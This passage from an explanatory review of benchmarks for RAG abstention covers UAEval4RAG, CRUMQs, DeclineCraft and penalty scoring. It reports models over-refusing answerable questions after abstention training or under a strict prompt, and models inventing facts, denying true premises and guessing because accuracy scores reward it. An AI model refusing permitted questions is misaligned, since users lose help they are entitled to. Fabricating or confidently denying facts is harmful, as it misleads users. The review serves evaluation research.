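| False presupposition | 81 / 77 | 94 / 93 | 74 / 73 |
| Nonsensical | 46 / 58 | 79 / 83 | 51 / 68 |
| Modality-limited | 32 / 42 | 88 / 90 | 16 / 40 |
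| Safety-concerned | 58 / 52 | 76 / 94 | 54 / 56 |
| Out-of-database | 81 / 85 | 95 / 97 | 77 / 79 |
| All six | 52.5 / 59.8 | 77.0 / 87.8 | 51.0 / 61.0 |

Underspecified requests were the hardest on average, though Gemini Pro did worse on modality-limited ones. The judge's prompt probably accounts for some of their difficulty, since it rejects both "I don't know" and a correct answer about Anthony Eden. But the difficulty is real, since newer models still struggled with underspecified questions when *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) put them inside longer conversations.

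Models handled out-of-database requests best on average, closely followed by false presuppositions. These are the two categories that bear most on hallucination. GPT-4o failed on 19% of the out-of-database requests, though its overall ratio of 52.5% on TriviaQA could be misread as showing that it made things up nearly half the time. The low failure rate did not carry over to a new batch of out-of-database questions that Liu and colleagues made in 2025. GPT-5 responded acceptably to only 28% of them, and models could answer some of the questions from memory.

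How well a system handled safety-concerned requests seemed to depend on how much material it had. In a separate comparison, a basic system with a GPT-4 model responded acceptably to 60% of these requests on HotpotQA and 63% on 2WikiMultihopQA, two collections with about 2.5 chunks per question. On MuSiQue, which has 4.0 chunks per question, the rate was 38%. Peng and colleagues suggest that systems with little information often reject such requests because they lack information. If so, some of the acceptable responses in this category were not a result of the system recognizing danger.

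### The prompt experiment

Changing the prompt made a bigger difference than changing the search. Peng and colleagues compared a default prompt with two others. The first, called the six-rule prompt here, tells the model how to handle each of the six categories, for example by asking for clarification if crucial information is missing or pointing out false assumptions. The other, the strict prompt, tells the model to use only the information in the context and to refuse if the answer is not there or the question is inappropriate. The table shows one search set-up for each collection, with joint scores recalculated from the other columns.

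| Collection and prompt | Answerable: answered (%) | Answerable: correct (%) | Unanswerable: acceptable (%) | Joint score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, default | 99.2 | 88.0 | 53.2 | 77.6 |
| TriviaQA, six-rule | 98.0 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| TriviaQA, strict | 80.0 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 77.3 |
| MuSiQue, default | 79.6 | 49.0 | 61.7 | 52.8 |
| MuSiQue, six-rule | 59.0 | 44.0 | 85.8 | 56.5 |
| MuSiQue, strict | 25.0 | 16.0 | 88.0 | 37.6 |

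The paper reports joint scores on MuSiQue of 62.78% for the default prompt and 86.54% for the six-rule prompt, but these do not follow from its formula. The formula gives the six-rule prompt an advantage of under 4 points, not 24.

On TriviaQA, the six-rule prompt raised the acceptable ratio by 31 points without lowering correctness. Most of that gain probably has little to do with hallucination. This experiment has no breakdown by category, but GPT-4o had scored 81% on both out-of-database requests and false presuppositions in the comparison of models. If it started from about the same level here, perfect scores in both categories would have added only about 6 points to the overall ratio. The other 25 would have to come from the remaining four categories. That is not surprising, because the prompt more or less repeats the grading criteria.

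The default and strict prompts score almost the same on TriviaQA, at 77.6% and 77.3%. If correctness and the acceptable ratio had equal weights, the strict prompt would score 78.9% and the default 70.6%. An operator who fears wrong answers more than unhelpful ones could reasonably prefer the strict prompt, at least on this collection.

On MuSiQue the strict prompt did much more harm, cutting correctness from 49% to 16%. Subtracting the correct answers from all the answers gives a rough count of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answerable questions, the system gave 49 right and 31 wrong answers with the default prompt, 44 right and 15 wrong with the six-rule prompt, and 16 right and 9 wrong with the strict one. Compared with the default prompt, the six-rule prompt lost 5 right answers and avoided 16 wrong ones, while the strict prompt lost 33 and avoided 22. The six-rule prompt did worse with a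 different search set-up on the same collection, losing 14 right answers and avoiding about 10 wrong ones.

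## CRUMQs: multi-step questions with a missing fact

Most questions in ELOQ and UAEval4RAG ask for one fact, such as who designed a terminal or when a resort opened. Real users often need several facts at once, and the documents may contain only some of them. Liu and colleagues argue that tests of RAG rarely include such questions. They also think the existing questions are too easy, because a model can often recognize a single-fact question as out of scope or answer it from memory, and many supposedly multi-step questions have a shortcut.

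The researchers call their own questions CRUMQs, a loose abbreviation of "uncheatable, realistic, unanswerable, and multi-hop queries". A hop is one step in the reasoning, from one fact to the next.

### Mixing inside and outside sources

UAEval4RAG writes each out-of-database question from a news article. Liu and colleagues combine outside articles with chunks from the knowledge base:

1. The program extracts topics from the collection.
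2. It gathers recent articles on those topics from outside the collection, using sources such as Google News and the medical database PubMed.
3. It assembles groups of two to six chunks from both the collection and the outside articles, and a language model writes a question and its answer from each group.
4. A verifier reads ten chunks from the collection and discards the question if they answer it.
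5. A filter selects questions by their number of steps and by six quality criteria.

The researchers reviewed some of the verifier's verdicts by hand. They also tried giving the generator smaller pieces of text, such as single claims extracted from the chunks, but whole chunks worked better.

### A chain with a missing link

A question is fully unanswerable if the collection has none of the facts it needs, and partly unanswerable if the collection has some of them. Suppose the knowledge base is the whole archive of Ostrey's newspaper, and a user asks, "What is the population of the town where the designer of Ostrey's new ferry terminal was born?" The answer takes three steps:

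| Step | Fact | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Brandt designed the terminal. | The archive |
| 2 | Brandt was born in Corrie. | A recent magazine profile, not in the archive |
| 3 | Corrie has 6,200 residents. | The archive |

This question is partly unanswerable because the archive lacks the second fact. It is probably harder for a model to decline than a fully unanswerable one, since the search will give the model most of an answer, including an article that names the designer and perhaps a few population figures.

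Verification is also harder. Suppose that an old report on a sandcastle contest in the archive calls one of the judges "Ana Brandt, a native of Corrie". That report supplies the missing step, but it doesn't mention ferries, terminals or populations, so a search for the question's wording could easily miss it, even with ten chunks. The program could find it by first finding the designer's name and then searching for that, or by searching for the missing fact itself, as Thakur and colleagues do for their questions. Using recent articles reduces the risk, because an older collection cannot contain this month's news, but a recent profile can mention a birthplace that an old article also gives.

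### Shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues called the shortcut problem "disconnected reasoning" in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020). A model uses disconnected reasoning when it answers a multi-step question correctly without connecting the facts that the question is supposed to require. If the question about Brandt asked for the population of the "island town" where she was born, and the passages gave a population for only one island town, a model could give that figure without knowing anything about Brandt.

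In a test of abstention, a shortcut can change the correct label. If the word "island" is enough to identify the town, the question can be answered from the archive, and a system that replies "6,200" has used its documents correctly. The verifier may still approve the question as unanswerable because nothing in the archive gives Brandt's birthplace.

Trivedi and colleagues also devised a probe to measure how much a model benefits from such shortcuts. They divide the passages that a question needs into two groups and give the model one group at a time. The model cannot connect facts from separate groups, so any points it still earns come from disconnected reasoning.

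Liu and colleagues ran this probe on CRUMQs and on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set of 2,556 multi-step questions that comes with the passages needed to answer them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first with all the necessary passages and then with the probe. Dividing the second score by the first gives the share of a model's performance that it can achieve without connecting the facts. For example, a model that scores 80 with all the passages and 76 on the probe has a share of 95%.

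The highest share for answering questions was 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG and 23.6% on CRUMQs. Liu and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of questions that models can answer through disconnected reasoning, but by their definition they are percentages of a model's score. The difference matters because the best model, given all the passages, scored 84.4 out of 100 on MultiHop-RAG and 31.9 on CRUMQs.

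The researchers take the score of 31.9 as a sign of difficulty. It may also reflect poor reference answers, which the generator wrote and which are used to score the models' replies. The score measures overlap in wording, so a correct reply to a question with a long reference answer can lose points just for its phrasing. Some reference answers may also be wrong. Either way, CRUMQs seem to leave much less room for shortcuts than MultiHop-RAG, whose "multi-step" questions hardly required combining the steps.

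### Scores on CRUMQs and on simpler questions

For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues made CRUMQs for two collections, the news articles of NeuCLIR and the web pages of TREC RAG 2025. They also ran UAEval4RAG on both collections to produce out-of-database questions for comparison. Each test used 3,048 questions. The main measure was UAEval4RAG's acceptable ratio.

With GPT-4o and four different search set-ups, the acceptable ratio was between 37% and 50% on the UAEval4RAG questions and between 23% and 34% on the CRUMQs. With just one of those set-ups, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 28% and 67% on the UAEval4RAG questions and between 23% and 28% on the CRUMQs. Gemini scored 48% on the UAEval4RAG questions and 23% on the CRUMQs.

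Liu and colleagues conclude that CRUMQs are harder and can therefore distinguish better between RAG systems. The results are consistent with CRUMQs being harder, but not with their distinguishing better, since the three models were 39 points apart on the simpler questions and only 5 points apart on the CRUMQs. When every model does badly on a test, the scores may not show how the models differ.

For every system, the acceptable ratio also fell steadily as the number of steps rose. Liu and colleagues see the number of steps as a useful way to set a test's difficulty, but it is less clear what adding steps changes. Each extra step gives the model another chance to fill a gap with an invented fact. It also gives the model another fact that it may report correctly before it reaches the gap, and the judge may have trouble rating such a reply.

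### Right answers to "unanswerable" questions

Each question has a reference answer, so the researchers could also measure how often a system gave it. If the questions were truly unanswerable and the models knew nothing about them, this accuracy would be close to zero. Across the three models, it was 26% to 39% on the UAEval4RAG questions and 12% to 19% on the CRUMQs.

Liu and colleagues attribute the right answers to parametric knowledge. That is probably a large part of the explanation, since recent articles contain many older facts, but the verifier may also have missed a passage that the tested system's own search found. The results with GPT-4o suggest that the search matters too. On the CRUMQs, GPT-4o gave the reference answer 18% of the time with one search set-up and 0% with another, although its parametric knowledge was the same in both. Either the first search found answers that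 the second did not, or the passages it found made the model more likely to answer from parametric knowledge. Asking GPT-4o the same questions without any documents would help to separate these two explanations.

The lower accuracy on CRUMQs is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't prove that the models know less about the subject. A model that knows where Brandt was born still fails if it has the wrong population for Corrie. If models often fail to reproduce the reference answer even after reading all the right passages, the low accuracy may also be partly due to problems with the reference answers.

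### Did the systems make things up?

As with UAEval4RAG, a low acceptable ratio does not necessarily mean that a system made things up. The table breaks the responses down further, as percentages of all responses. Its last column is calculated from the three before it.

| System and questions | Acceptable | Rejected the question | Asked for clarification | Gave the reference answer | Gave another answer |
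|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with BGE search, UAEval4RAG | 50 | 94 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with BGE search, CRUMQs | 29 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with another search, CRUMQs | 34 | 48 | 6 | 18 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, UAEval4RAG | 48 | 51 | 0 | 39 | 10 |

With the BGE search, GPT-4o practically never answered a CRUMQ, so it can have made up almost no answers. Yet the judge found only 29% of its responses acceptable, one of the lower scores. The discussion of the results does not mention this gap. Requests for clarification account for some of it, since clarifying the question would not add the missing fact to the collection. But 80 of every 100 responses were refusals, and even if the judge rejected every request for clarification, it must also have rejected at least 51 of those refusals. Perhaps they were too bare or did not identify what was missing.

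Gemini's 48% on the UAEval4RAG questions is misleading in a different way. Thirty-nine percent of its responses were answers that matched the reference answer, and only about 10% were answers that did not. The matching answers may lack support in the documents, but they are not fabrications.

In the third row, 28% of the responses gave an answer other than the reference answer. This is the best available upper estimate of fabrication on CRUMQs for that system, and it is still too high if some of those responses were reasonable partial answers. A system could respond to the question about Brandt in several ways:

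- "I don't have that information."
- "Ana Brandt designed the terminal, but the archive does not say where she was born."
- "Ana Brandt designed the terminal. If she was born in Ostrey, the figure is 4,100."
- "The population is 4,100."

The second reply is the most useful because it reports a fact that the archive supports and tells the user what to look for next. A judge choosing between "answered" and "unanswered" could reasonably give it either label. The third reply is a hedge, and its harm depends on whether the reader notices the "if". Only the last reply plainly presents an unsupported answer as fact, and only it hides the missing step.

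One fix would be to grade the steps separately. A reply would fail only if it supplied a fact that the documents lack, and it could earn extra credit for identifying the missing fact. Because the generator writes each question from known chunks, the program already has a record of which chunks came from outside the collection. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar idea for future work, examining whether systems can identify what makes a question unanswerable.

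In other recent tests, models were much better at noticing that a fact was missing. Brehme and Jatowt also used generated multi-step questions, and checked only whether the model stated that its context was insufficient. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B did so for more than 99% of the questions, and GPT-5 nano for 94%. When a model didn't notice the missing fact, it answered from memory, sometimes correctly. Newer or larger models cannot explain the difference, because Flash-Lite is a smaller model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 23% on CRUMQs. The difference more likely comes from the simpler grading rule and the fixed context, which removes the search step from the test.

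In *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question answering for businesses, a Gemini 3.5 model got full marks on all 20 unanswerable questions. With so few questions, a model that fails on one in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Gemini also got full marks on them without any documents, but it answered only about 3% of the 80 answerable questions correctly, so a program that always abstained would have done nearly as well. With document retrieval, Gemini again got full marks on the unanswerable questions but only 34% on the answerable multi-step ones. Giving it further tools raised that to 70%, so for this model, finding and combining facts was a bigger problem than abstaining when one was missing.

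## DeclineCraft: questions about facts newer than the documents

A model may have learned a fact in training even if the documents don't contain it, as correct answers to some CRUMQs suggested. Even search agents, which could look up an answer, sometimes rely on what they learned in training. Testing whether a system recognizes that it lacks an answer therefore requires questions that neither the documents nor the model's training can answer.

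For DeclineCraft, a benchmark from October 2026, Thakur and colleagues saved pages from the Minecraft Wiki, a reference site about the video game, as they stood on 31 March 2025. The tested systems can search only this saved copy of 2,642 pages. The unanswerable questions come from 170 pages created after that date. If a model's training data also ended before then, the model has no source for the answer and should abstain.

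A game suits this method because its developers keep adding items and creatures, and the wiki's history shows when each page appeared. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had already tested models on questions whose answers changed after their training, but gave them no documents. DeclineCraft gives the model passages on closely related subjects, as a real RAG system would.

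The benchmark has 300 unanswerable questions and 700 answerable ones. Anyone can rebuild it with a later date once newer models have learned about the current additions.

### Five steps to a question

One of the unanswerable questions is about armour for horses. On 29 July 2025, Minecraft's developers released a test version of the game that included copper horse armour, and the wiki gained a page about it the same day. The frozen copy covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. The question came about as follows:

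1. The generator, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, read three random chunks from the frozen copy and wrote a short scenario in a player's voice. The player is riding a horse across the plains and preparing to jump a fence gate.
2. The program found the ten chunks of the newer pages that were most similar to the scenario. It dropped any technical ones and picked one at random from the best five left. This one was about copper horse armour.
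3. The generator compared that chunk with the three most similar chunks in the frozen copy and listed up to six facts that only the newer chunk contained. The program picked one at random: copper horse armour gives 4 armour points.
4. The generator wrote a question with that fact as its answer, and the program added it to the scenario. The player now asks how many armour points copper horse armour would provide.
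5. The verifier, Gemma 4 31B, checked that the frozen copy neither contained the fact nor answered the question.

Answerable questions go through the same steps, except that the chunk in step 2 comes from the frozen copy.

The jump has nothing to do with armour, but it affects the search because the system searches with the scenario and the question together. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, at least one of the five retrieved chunks is a source of the scenario. When Thakur and colleagues reran ten of the models without the scenarios, the average abstention rate rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Real users often describe their situation before asking a question, so tests with bare questions probably make systems look a little better than they are.

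### Why denying the premise counts as a failure

Models responded to the horse armour question in three ways. Gemma 4 31B abstained, replying that the retrieved passages listed only the other four kinds and that it would need to know whether copper horse armour exists. Qwen3 32B, which also had retrieved passages, denied the premise. It said copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points, then offered the value for gold. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, made up a value of 8.

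Thakur and colleagues count only the first response as correct. The frozen pages show what the game contained in March 2025, but the user may be asking later, when an item missing from those pages could exist. Qwen's denial would have been true in March 2025, but the model had no way to check whether it still was. A player who already had copper horse armour would notice the mistake, but another program might act on the answer without detecting it.

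Chatbots made the same mistake in January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), when Wired magazine asked about the capture, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. When asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR argues that such confident denials could convince people that someone has manipulated them.

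Correcting a false premise can help the user more than abstaining when the documents support the correction, as the article did for the question about the ferry terminal's grant. But nothing in the frozen wiki contradicts the existence of copper horse armour. A model with only these pages can't distinguish a new item from an invented one, so "I can't find that item" is the right reply to both.

The prompt is easier to criticize because it doesn't mention that the game may contain items newer than the model's sources. A system's operator could easily add a sentence saying so, though Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether this would reduce denials.

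Counting denials as abstentions can change which models score higher. With one retrieval, Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 family on 35.1%. Under a lenient rule that counts denials, the rates are 72.0% and 73.9%.

### Checks on the questions

A new page can contain old facts. For example, a page about copper tools may repeat a rule that has applied to iron tools for years. When Thakur and colleagues tested three generators, their verifier at the time rejected 17–20% of the unanswerable drafts because the frozen copy already stated the fact. Relying on dates alone would therefore have mislabelled many questions as unanswerable.

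The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B as the final verifier because it was stricter. In a pilot run, it rejected 11 of 213 answerable drafts because the frozen copy did not support them, while the alternative, Laguna S 2.1, rejected none of 144. The researchers then reviewed the questions by hand. They found that the frozen copy answered none of the unanswerable questions, but they replaced 21 that made no sense in the game, such as one about a creeper (a monster without arms) wielding a diamond sword.

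A filter rejects questions that contain words such as "new", "recently" or "added", or that name a month or year, because these would reveal that the question is about a fact newer than the documents. The researchers did not show the list of rejected terms to the generator, because showing it had made the questions stiffer and easier to classify.

They also considered wording when they chose the generator. For each of the three candidates, they trained a simple classifier to tell its answerable and unanswerable questions apart by phrasing, ignoring the names of items. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.65 for Qwen3 235B, 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.52 for Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, which they chose. With fewer than 200 questions per candidate, the difference between the last two could be due to chance. On the finished benchmark, the classifier scored 0.57.

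### Right answers without a source

Published training cutoff dates show that most of the tested models could not have read the newer pages. There are no such dates for the Qwen and GLM models, all of which came out after March 2025. Thakur and colleagues therefore ran an audit in which every model answered the 300 unanswerable questions without retrieval. Three judge models compared the answers with reference answers from the newer pages and gave half marks for partly correct ones.

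GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored highest, at 19.8%. Its stated training cut-off is June 2024, well before the first of the newer pages, so if that date is accurate, it must have been guessing. Some of the answers can be guessed. Sportskeeda's *New copper horse armor will arrive soon in Minecraft copper update* gives leather horse armour 3 points, copper 4 and iron 5, and Minecraft's release notes also give copper 4. A model would get this right if it assumed that copper ranked between leather and iron.

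The researchers deliberately kept questions that a model can answer only by assuming that an old rule applies to a new item. Such a guess may be right, but the model cannot verify it. Keeping these questions is reasonable in a test of abstention, though it means that a hedged guess such as "probably 4, since copper seems to fall between leather and iron" is penalized as much as a bare "8".

None of the models without a published date scored higher than GPT-OSS, and Thakur and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that those models had learned the newer pages. The total score alone would be weak evidence, because a model gets no points for abstaining or denying the premise, but these models also did worse on the questions they attempted. GPT-OSS earned 20.3% of the available marks on its attempts, compared with 8–15% for the GLM and Qwen families. Qwen3.5's frequent denials also support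 this conclusion, since a model that had learned about copper horse armour would be unlikely to deny that it exists. The audit could still miss a few leaked facts, but probably not enough to change the main results.

### One search helps, further searches hurt

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without thinking (writing out reasoning before answering), for a total of 40 set-ups. The table gives averages over these set-ups, as percentages. The third row is calculated from the two above it.

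| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 50.5 | 29.8 | 36.1 |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

A single retrieval significantly raised the abstention rate in 38 of the 40 set-ups, while models also attempted more of the answerable questions. About half of the gain in abstentions came from fewer denials and half from fewer unsupported answers. Seeing a list of horse armours without copper probably helps models notice the gap. The prompts may also have contributed. With retrieval, the stock reply is that the context does not contain the answer, which models may give more readily than the stock reply without retrieval, "I do not know the answer."

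The models behind these averages differed widely. With one retrieval, Qwen3-Next abstained on 13.0% of the unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking abstained on 87.7%, but it also abstained on 21% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B without thinking had the best balance, abstaining on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and only about 4% of the answerable ones.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that search had the opposite effect on abstention. It lowered the average abstention rate across nine models from about 54% to 48%, although more than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The questions probably explain the difference. Many of that study's questions are unanswerable from their wording alone, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, so a search can only add distractions. The wording of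 the copper question doesn't show that the answer is missing, so the model needs the retrieved passages to find out.

In both studies, models tended to abstain less when they searched more than once. In DeclineCraft's repeated retrieval, the model judges whether its five chunks are enough. If not, it writes up to five follow-up questions and the program searches for those, for at most two more rounds. Compared with a single retrieval, this significantly lowered abstention in 30 of the 40 set-ups and significantly raised it in none. Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini up to 19 searches. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention rate on unanswerable ones kept falling.

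For example, one DeclineCraft question asks about the types of Sulfur Cube. There are twelve, but the creature is missing from the frozen copy. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one retrieval, it abstained. After further rounds, it found the page on the Magma Cube, claimed that this creature was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

Xie and colleagues found that six models abstained on 16–20% of unanswerable questions when a search returned only passages that seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when it returned only passages indicating that there was no answer. Passages indicating no answer made up just 13–22% of what the searches returned, so a model that keeps searching for a missing fact will mostly collect more passages that seem to support an answer.

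The extra text may cause some of the drop in abstention, regardless of how the model found it. On 11 of the DeclineCraft models, the average abstention rate was 56.8% with five chunks, 51.7% with ten chunks from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated retrieval. Rewriting the query and reordering the results also lowered the average, from 54.7% to 49.8% across 12 models, though few of the differences for individual models were significant. Plain keyword search had the highest abstention rate, 59.4%, but led to less accurate answers to the answerable questions.

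The first search already found the right chunk for 91% of the answerable questions, so further rounds of retrieval had little room to improve accuracy. In a collection where the first search often fails, repeated retrieval might add enough correct answers for an operator to accept that the system abstains less often on unanswerable questions.

### Size, age and thinking

Larger models answered more accurately but did not abstain more reliably. Across the 20 models with published weights, size had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy and −0.24 with abstention rate, the latter not statistically significant. Abstention also had no significant link to release date across all 27 models. Samples this small could miss a moderate effect, but Kirichenko and colleagues also found that size had almost no effect on abstention among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

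Under the lenient rule, newer models decline significantly more often because they deny the premise more often. By this measure, at least, they haven't become better at identifying questions they can't answer.

Thinking had a similar effect. Without retrieval, turning thinking on lowered the abstention rate by an average of 14 percentage points across the 13 models tested with and without it. It turned 372 abstentions into denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. The average fall disappears under the lenient rule, so thinking made the models more likely to declare that an item did not exist, but not more likely to answer overall.

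With one retrieval, thinking had an average effect close to zero on the abstention rate because it affected models in opposite directions. It raised the rate of Qwen3 8B from 35.0% to 63.4% and lowered that of Gemma 4 31B from 83.3% to 65.0%. An operator would have to test the effect on the particular model.

Other studies give little reason to expect thinking to help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than versions without this training. The reasoning models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests models on questions about a robot's surroundings, also found that thinking did not make abstention more reliable.

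A model's tendency to override its own doubts may be easy to change. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), training on a single unanswerable question made a model do this nearly ten times less often. The training did not change how well the model detected faulty questions internally. This fits Lavi and colleagues' finding that models represent internally that an answer is missing but do not always act on it.

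### Models trained to abstain

Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models trained specifically to abstain. Two were trained with Trust-Align, a method for RAG that Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) presented in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. They trained models on about 19,000 questions with retrieved documents, each paired with a good response and a bad one. If the documents did not contain the answer, the good response was a refusal.

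The third, Abstain-R1 (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), learned from rewards instead, without retrieved documents. On an answerable question, it got 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly named what was missing. Suppose a model cannot name the missing information and would answer wrongly if it tried. If *p* is the chance that the question is unanswerable, "I don't know" earns 0.3*p* − (1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 77%, so the reward discourages abstaining on a vague suspicion.

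The table compares these models with the ones they were trained from, using one retrieval.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained (%) | Answerable: attempted (%) | Answerable: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 (35.7 before training) | 43.6 | 22.7 (49.1 before) |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 (57.0 before training) | 42.7 | 24.5 (57.9 before) |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7 (35.7 before training) | 73.1 | 44.9 (49.1 before) |

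Both Trust-Align models declined more than half of the answerable questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Song and colleagues trained them to refuse whenever the documents lack the answer, whereas DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. But missing documents can explain only a small part of the refusals, since Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions and the search had missed the right chunk for only about 63. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes over-refusal as a known risk of training models to abstain.

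Abstain-R1 struck a better balance between abstaining and answering, mostly because it uses its own prompt. With that prompt, the untrained model abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% with the standard prompt. Training added another 12 points, but it also lowered the share of answerable questions the model attempted by about 3 points.

A prompt alone can also cause over-refusal. Thakur and colleagues gave six ordinary models one chunk per question and told them to answer only from the context. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions and 33–78% of the answerable ones. Many refusals of answerable questions were appropriate, though, because the chunk was the right one for only 46% of those questions.

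### One game, one wiki

All these results come from one well-kept wiki about one game. The tested models are also modest by late-2026 standards. OpenAI's are small versions or open models, Google's closed models are from its cheaper Flash line, and none are from Anthropic. The comparisons between retrieval methods are probably more durable than the rates, since they held across many kinds of model.

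Labelling premise denials is difficult even for people. Three annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about responses that used the stock abstention sentence and then denied that the item existed. Bias in the judge is also hard to rule out, because Gemma 4 26B-A4B labelled all the responses, including its own and those of Gemma 4 31B, and these two models had the best overall balance of abstention and attempts. Two judges from other model families agreed with it on 92.8% and 86.8% of a sample of 1,008 labels, which limits how large a bias could be. The researchers also tested whether the accuracy judges favoured their own families and found an effect of only 1–2 points, but they did not run that test on the abstention labels.

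The method also covers only one way documents go out of date. Its unanswerable questions come from new pages, so most concern things the frozen copy doesn't mention. Often a new fact replaces an old one instead. If the library raised its annual leave from 25 days to 27, a system with last year's handbook would find a passage supporting "25" and give that answer, with no sign that information was missing. DeclineCraft leaves out such cases because it takes no unanswerable questions from pages that already existed in March 2025.

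## Existing questions whose supporting document is missing

A tester can also create unanswerable questions without having a model write them, by taking ordinary questions with known sources and leaving those sources out of the knowledge base. These questions come with reference answers, so the tester can also check how many of the unsupported answers are true. Two studies from 2026 did this, one of them by accident.

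### Eighteen pages without the answer

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared three commercial RAG products: OpenAI's file search, Google's Gemini File Search and CustomGPT.ai. All three researchers disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, and they released every reply and every judge's vote for others to check. CustomGPT.ai did not come first in the main ranking.

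The 1,000 test questions ask for short facts, such as which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. The researchers collected one web page per question and uploaded all 1,000 pages to each product. A check then showed that 18 of the pages did not state the fact needed to answer their question. The researchers kept these 18 questions and called them canaries, because a system that answers one must be going beyond its documents.

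The paper states that no page in the collection supports an answer to a canary, but the check it describes in detail covers only each question's own page. Another page could contain the fact, though this seems unlikely. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) compiled the questions for *SimpleQA Verified* and made sure that no two shared a source page. They designed the set to test models' recall without search, so a model has a fair chance of answering a canary from memory.

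### Why a wrong answer costs four points

Most tests of language models count only right answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this rewards guessing, because a guess might be right, while abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, the larger set behind SimpleQA Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets over three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Developers choose models and training methods by accuracy scores, so models keep guessing.

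An old remedy is to subtract points for errors. Do Rosario and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns on average:

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so answering improves the expected score only above 80% confidence. In general, a penalty of *L* points gives a threshold of *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

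Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adapt to it. They tested this on four leading models from late 2025, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under plain accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Models were still overconfident when told the rule. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if it had always abstained.

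Do Rosario and colleagues did not tell the products about the penalty, so the scores reflect how each product responds when a customer simply asks a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the penalty out is closer to real use, since users rarely specify how confident a system should be.

Any answer to a canary loses four points, even a correct one. Under the ordinary rule, a system that is 95% likely to be right about a canary would gain 0.75 points on average by answering.

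### Similar accuracy, different abstention

Each product responded to the 1,000 questions three times. A small model sorted the replies into answers and abstentions, and three judge models from different companies graded the answers. All three judges agreed on 98.9% of them.

| Product | Accuracy (%) | Abstained (%) | Right when answering (%) | Canaries answered (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
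| OpenAI | 94.8 | 3.3 | 98.0 | 22.2 | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6 | 11.1 | 97.5 | 16.7 | 0.767 |

Gemini's score shows how the rules combine. It gave right answers 96.8% of the time and abstained 0.2% of the time, which leaves 3.0% wrong answers:

0.968 − 4 × 0.030 = 0.848

However, 33 of its right answers were to canaries. Each of these drops from +1 to −4, a loss of 5 points, and there were 3,000 replies in total:

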